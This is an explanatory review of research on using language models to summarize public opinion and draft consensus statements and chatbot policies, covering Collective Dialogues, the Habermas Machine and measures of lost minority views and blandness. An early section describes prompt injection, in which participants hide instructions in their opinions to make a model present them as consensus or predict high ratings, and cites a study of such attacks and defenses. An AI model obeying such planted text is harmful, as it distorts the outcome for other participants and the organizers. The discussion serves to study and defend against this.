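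Lazar and Manuali argue that models tend to repeat what many people say and miss rare but important contributions, such as a warning from a few people that a policy would seriously harm them. They also cite researchers who had models summarize public comments to a US government agency and found that the summaries changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Human summarizers make such mistakes too, but Lazar and Manuali reply that different people's biases partly cancel out and that people can answer for their errors, whereas one model may repeat the same bias in every summary. This is a strong argument against using a single model across a whole government, but it is weaker when the alternative is a single tired official.

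Even an error-free transcript of a discussion omits a doubtful look, the tone of the teachers' laughter in Kolkata and the silence of somebody who has given up. If a model's summary leaves out the silent participants, it will show more agreement than there was. Asking everyone a short written question after the discussion would recover some of what they held back.

Participants can also deliberately distort a summary through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to a model in text it is only supposed to process. For example, a participant might end an opinion with an instruction to present it as the consensus. The model reads the opinions together with the organizer's instructions, so it may follow the participant's instruction instead. Fish and colleagues warn that their process needs protection against this before anyone uses it for important decisions, and Lazar and Manuali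 point out that higher stakes give people more reason to try it. The selection loop offers some defense, because a planted statement still needs high predicted ratings from other people. But the statement could also contain an instruction to predict a high rating.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated prompt-injection attacks on model-written consensus statements to examine how their success varies with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric. The simulations used data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. Gudiño-Rosero also investigated a defense that detects injections, converts opinions into a structured form and trains the model further. Structured opinions should help because they leave less room for a hidden command.

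### Measuring the loss

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) compared summaries from 18 models. The researchers first asked 4,500 people to write an opinion on a question. Each person then rated a summary of other people's opinions on the same question, including how well it represented their own. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which scores how well a summary represents a given opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

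The researchers then collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model represented less well the people who answered yes than those who did not. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. When software instead picked out opinions with unusual content, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Random groups of the same size as these had a gap of at most 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the difference.

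The participants who felt unusual and those who held unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One participant who felt unusual had written only that they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, a view many others shared. Another held the rare opinion that tariffs would restart conversations about race, but did not feel in the minority. An organizer who looks only for people who feel unusual will miss most of those with rare opinions, and vice versa.

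A gap of 0.08 is large relative to the models' overall scores, which differed by only about 0.07 between the best and worst models. The judge model is a greater source of doubt than the size of the gap, because its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model). A short summary must also leave something out, and even a perfectly proportional one would give rare views less space. The gaps therefore show that minorities get less coverage, but don't establish that they get less than their fair share.

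Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then stopped improving. One long prompt is therefore unlikely to make good use of thousands of comments. Newer models may do better than these, which date from 2025 or earlier. But averages can hide the loss of minority views, as they did with the condensed criteria in the 2026 CoVal data.

### Letting participants check the slate

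For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose that participants vote on one another's statements alongside the model's slate. The organizer adopts the slate only if none of the participants' statements reveals a BJR violation. Otherwise the organizer can repeat the process or choose a slate that satisfies BJR among the statements people voted on.

Suppose a biased or manipulated model had returned A and B in the six-person example. Person 5 proposes C. Persons 4, 5 and 6 rate it 5, 6 and 5, above the 4 each gave B, and three people are enough to block the slate. The vote catches the error whatever its cause. Lazar and Manuali object that people on the losing side can't inspect how a model combined everyone's opinions. The vote partly answers this objection, because anybody can count the ratings.

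The check has limits, however. If person 6 had rated C at 4, only two people would have had a complaint and the slate would have passed. Somebody also has to write the rival statement well enough for others to support it. The number of ratings grows quickly too. If 100 participants each propose one statement, rating all of them and a slate of five takes 10,500 ratings, and skipping some could hide a violation. A large enough group could also block a fair slate by rating it dishonestly.

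Neither pilot included this vote. The closest test was in the abortion pilot, where the researchers used the judges' ratings to check whether any statement on one slate revealed a violation by the other. A violation would have required a group of 20 people with a complaint. The largest such group for the slate from the full process had five people, who gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in all cases and rated their assigned statement lower. The largest group for the plain-prompt slate had nine.

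This is encouraging, but each slate was compared with only five alternatives, all written by a model. Participants might have proposed statements with more support. Even a perfect vote would not have put the total ban on the slate, because BJR does not guarantee a statement to a group of five in 100. An organizer who wants readers to know about such views has to publish them beside the slate, with the number of people who supported each.

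## Drafting policy text that different groups will support

A slate's statements may contradict one another, but a company that wants rules for a chatbot needs a single text. The Collective Dialogues team had GPT-4 draft such texts from public opinion. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team did this three times with the US public, on medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines.

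A collective dialogue is an online exchange in which many people answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. United Nations envoys had already held such dialogues in Libya and Iraq. The team borrowed the idea of starting from points that opposing sides already accept, which is used in peace talks. The finished policy is a list of clauses, each one a rule for the AI.

### From public answers to a draft

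The process has eight steps:

1. **Public dialogue.** Between 250 and 300 people learn about the issue on the platform Remesh, read one another's views and suggest how an AI assistant should behave.
2. **Selection.** Software picks the answers with the highest bridging agreement.
3. **Summary.** GPT-4 summarizes the ideas in those answers.
4. **Clauses.** GPT-4 writes policy clauses from the summary, the answers themselves and two examples of good clauses.
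5. **Scoring.** Software ranks the clauses by how well the public's answers justify them.
6. **Human choice.** The facilitators choose 7 to 15 clauses from the 30 to 40 that GPT-4 typically writes.
7. **Revision.** Experts suggest changes. Another 250 to 300 people then say what worries them about the policy and give reasons for and against it, and the facilitators revise it again.
8. **Final vote.** About 1,000 people read the policy and the main reasons on each side, then vote on every clause and on the whole.

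Bridging agreement is the lowest level of agreement with a statement found in any of a set of demographic groups. If a1 to aN are the shares of each group that agree with an answer, then:

b = min(a1, ..., aN)

Suppose 72%, 60% and 81% of three groups agree with one answer, and 90%, 85% and 40% agree with another. The second has a slightly higher average, 0.717 against 0.71, but the first scores higher on bridging agreement, 0.60 against 0.40, because at least 60% of every group agrees with it. The score doesn't depend on the size of the groups or on extra support outside the least satisfied one. Konya and colleagues developed a more flexible formula that lets an organizer choose anything between this rule and a plain average, but they didn't use it in the three runs.

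To score a clause, the software finds the answer that best supports it. GPT-4 then rates how far the clause follows from that answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team calls this rating entailment. The justification score is the entailment multiplied by the answer's bridging agreement. In the team's example, an entailment of 0.8 and a bridging agreement of 0.6 give a score of 0.48.

The text behind that example shows how loose an entailment of 0.8 can be. The clause told the AI to link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The public's answer applied only to users who clearly meant to make a health decision based on vaccine information, and it also said the AI should recommend seeing a professional. GPT-4 dropped the condition and the recommendation and added the links and studies. People who agreed with the answer might well accept the clause too, but they had voted for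 something narrower.

Any summary bias in step 3 can also carry over into the rules. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that model-written summaries change with the order in which the model receives the opinions. Giving GPT-4 the original answers as well as the summary probably reduces this risk.

### What the doctors changed, and how people voted

The first medical draft told the AI to offer options based on research from "trusted sources" but didn't define the term. Doctors who read it asked for the sources to be ranked, so the team added a clause that puts medical societies' guidelines first, followed by meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies), single randomized trials, observational studies and finally doctors' opinions.

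This made the rule much easier to apply. But only 64% of voters supported the new clause, the second-lowest figure in the medical policy. The clause calling for regular updates got 74% support in that policy, and 92% and 88% in the other two. That clause is hard to object to, and it gives no guidance on how a chatbot should answer users.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
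| People recruited | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of recruiting them | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Lowest support in any demographic group | 70% | 75% | 72% |

Each run took about two weeks. The groups were defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. The vaccine result is the most impressive because the team chose that subject as a stress test, and 87% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans still supported the same policy.

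### How much the support figures prove

The votes that determine which answers GPT-4 receives are mostly predictions. Each participant votes on a small fraction of the answers, and Remesh estimates the rest by combining a language model with a statistical model. In one set of results from 273 people, 55% agreed that the AI should give all available information on a disputed vaccine question and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and 55% also agreed that it should stay off the topic. Among the groups displayed, the second answer had higher bridging agreement, at 51% compared with 46%. Perhaps many people would accept either answer, or perhaps the predictions pull the estimates toward the average. Either way, a gap of a few points between groups of about 100 people is a weak reason to prefer one answer. The final vote avoids the uncertainty from predictions because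 people vote directly on the clauses.

GPT-4 also rates how well its own clauses follow from the public's answers, though the facilitators see each clause beside its supporting answer and can disagree. It then compares the finished policy with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts, but this was an easy test to pass because rules about citing sources or giving first aid rarely touch on human rights. GPT-4 rated between 73% and 87% of the comparisons as unrelated.

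The facilitators have a lot of influence. They write the educational material and the questions, choose the clauses, find the experts (here through personal contacts) and decide how to respond to criticism. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that a biased or ignorant facilitator could damage the process, and propose a detailed guide, more standardized decisions and more transparency.

The biggest gap is that voters never saw a rival draft, such as a policy that people had written from the same answers or a chatbot's existing rules. The 75% support therefore shows that most people found the policy acceptable, but not that GPT-4 or bridging agreement made it better. Even the abortion pilot in Generative Social Choice included a plain prompt for comparison.

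The choice of groups also affects the result. In the medical vote, 87% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI supported the policy, but only 54% of those who were more concerned than excited did. If the team had also grouped people by their attitude to AI, the lowest support in any group would have been 54% instead of 70%. People who were more concerned than excited made up only 26% of the sample, compared with 52% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey. Konya and colleagues estimate that true support could be up to ten points lower as a result.

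Their general reply is that this was a proof of concept, and that many ordinary ways of making decisions have far more limitations. They also found that 75% of participants tended to trust the process, rising to 82% in the final dialogue. OpenAI took this as a sign that expert curation and a final human vote preserve trust in a process that uses AI. However, the published explanation that participants read just before the trust question mentions the experts but not GPT-4. It says only that "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy". Unless another screen told them, these participants did not know that the process they were rating was partly automated.

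### Why common ground can be bland

Searching for agreement can lead to homogenized policy text. Every detail in a clause gives some group a reason to reject it, while a vague phrase such as "use trusted sources" lets each group imagine its own sources. The scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a tool that teaches people to find consensus, warns that a statement such as "the wage should be fair" may have high support but low quality.

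A search for common ground can also hide people who refuse to compromise, such as the Collective Dialogues participants who opposed any restriction on an AI's answers. If they made up 15% of every demographic group, a clause that restricts answers could still have a bridging agreement of 0.85. The measure protects groups such as women, Republicans or the non-religious, but not a minority spread thinly across all of them.

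One could treat every person as a separate group. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) similarly searches for the text that best suits the least satisfied participant, measured by how predictable the text is to a model given that person's opinion. This may work for a handful of people, but with a thousand, a single firm opponent would lower the score of every meaningful rule. Publishing the objections is more practical, and the Collective Dialogues team did give its final voters reasons against each policy. But it favored the reasons that most people agreed with, so an unpopular objection could still be left out.

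### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, wrote group statements that participants preferred to those of human mediators. It works with groups of up to five. Each member writes an opinion, and one model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and software combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner. The system writes revised versions, and the members vote again.

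This gives the Habermas Machine two advantages as an experiment. The people who contributed opinions also judged the resulting statements, and human mediators wrote competing statements, a comparison that Collective Dialogues lacked. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports only a modest margin, though, with just over 56% preferring the machine's statements.

The critiques improved the statements and changed whose views they reflected. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a reassessment by members of the original team, reports that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but that the minority had more than its share after the critiques. This is plausible if people who dislike a draft have the most to say about it. A round of criticism can therefore keep dissent in the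 text, but it may also make that dissent look more common than it is.

Tessler and colleagues warn that simply adding people to a group and optimizing for their approval might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in two more rounds. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. But a view held by one person at each table could vanish in the first round, even though 100 people hold it. The proposal still needs testing, as does the assumption that people state their opinions sincerely when a real decision depends on them.

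Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion steered toward consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives humans a secondary role. According to a critique in Communications of the ACM, people who think an AI is neutral may examine its statements less closely, which would turn the system into a "consensus machine".

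Participants wrote the opinions and critiques and cast the votes, so they did more than approve a finished text. But they never talked to one another, which supports Palomo Hernández's point. Tessler and colleagues answer part of the criticism by treating the output as a proposal that people may reject. They add that common ground can include a statement of what the group disagrees about. Including one would make the text less bland and more useful to whoever has to decide next.

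### Measuring the blandness

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) did not find that more ambiguous texts have broader support. The team, which includes Konya and Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's developers, had expected this pattern, which should appear if vague clauses win votes. They measure ambiguity by asking raters whether a text permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases. If a share x of the judgments on a case is "permitted", the disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. The text's ambiguity is the average disagreement over all cases.

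They applied this to four public discussions on Polis, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Ambiguous statements were no better at winning support from both main opinion groups. In the Habermas Machine's data, when statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The number who disagreed barely changed.

Language models rated the policies in these tests in place of people. On 20 campus speech policies that Dong and colleagues also had people rate, the models' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. The tests are still useful evidence against the idea that voters reward vagueness, and the Collective Dialogues votes also count against it. In the policy on wars, 94% supported a ban on revealing details that could endanger individuals, and 91% supported a ban on fake news reports and fake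 statements by world leaders. But a process that counts only yes and no votes can't distinguish lukewarm support from strong support, so a vague clause may look as good as a precise one unless people are also asked how strongly they agree.

Bland statements may come more from the model's own writing than from the voters. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) examines an experiment in which the developers of Polis asked Claude for statements likely to win consensus in Bowling Green, Kentucky. One of Claude's suggestions was that "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community". Residents had already agreed on far more specific things in the original consultation, voting 214 to 7 for a fiber internet option and 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project shouldn't vote on it. Claude was working from its own summary, which had left out the names of streets and companies.

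Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which a group seems to agree on something too empty to act on. Comparing the residents' statements with Claude's shows that broad agreement doesn't require vague language, and that a model can miss specific agreement that already exists. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Connor chose the residents' most popular statements, nobody voted on Claude's, and the model dates from 2023.

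In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in a game. Participants described an abstract shape to random partners over 40 rounds until the group settled on shared wording. When one in eight players was an AI agent, the group adopted the humans' style, and 80% of its final descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. When three in four were agents, only 5% did, and the group talked about triangles and squares. A standard score for the concreteness of the words fell from 2.986 to 2.724. The explanation is that the agents' descriptions resembled one another from the start, because they came from the same model. This may also apply to writing policy, although that is a very different task from describing shapes.

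Testing a draft on simulated participants is a poor way to check for this problem. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated participants agree with each other more than the people they stand in for. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), model agents moved toward shared positions while facts dropped out of their discussion.

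### Reviewing a model's draft

Part of the remedy is a better prompt. Fish and colleagues prompt the model in PROSE, their slate-writing software, to express a single, clear stance in great detail and not to list several viewpoints, and they set a minimum length. Taking one stance suits a slate, where another statement can represent the other side, but in a single policy it could make one group's view sound like everyone's.

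Human reviewers can catch problems that the prompt doesn't prevent, if they have the right material. In Collective Dialogues, reviewers saw each clause with the answer that best supported it, which helps them reject a clause nobody asked for. To notice a popular answer that GPT-4 never turned into a clause, they also need a list of the selected answers, each with the clause, if any, that covers it. Reviewers should also test each clause on a few difficult cases, as Dong and colleagues did with their raters. If they disagree about what the chatbot should do, the clause needs rewriting before the vote.

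In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) calls for independent tests of whether AI tools preserve dissenting and rare contributions as well as human summarizers do, and would keep any tool that fails out of public use. Collective Dialogues could have run a version of this test at little extra cost. It had already recruited 1,000 voters for each policy, and half of them could have judged a draft that people wrote from the same answers.
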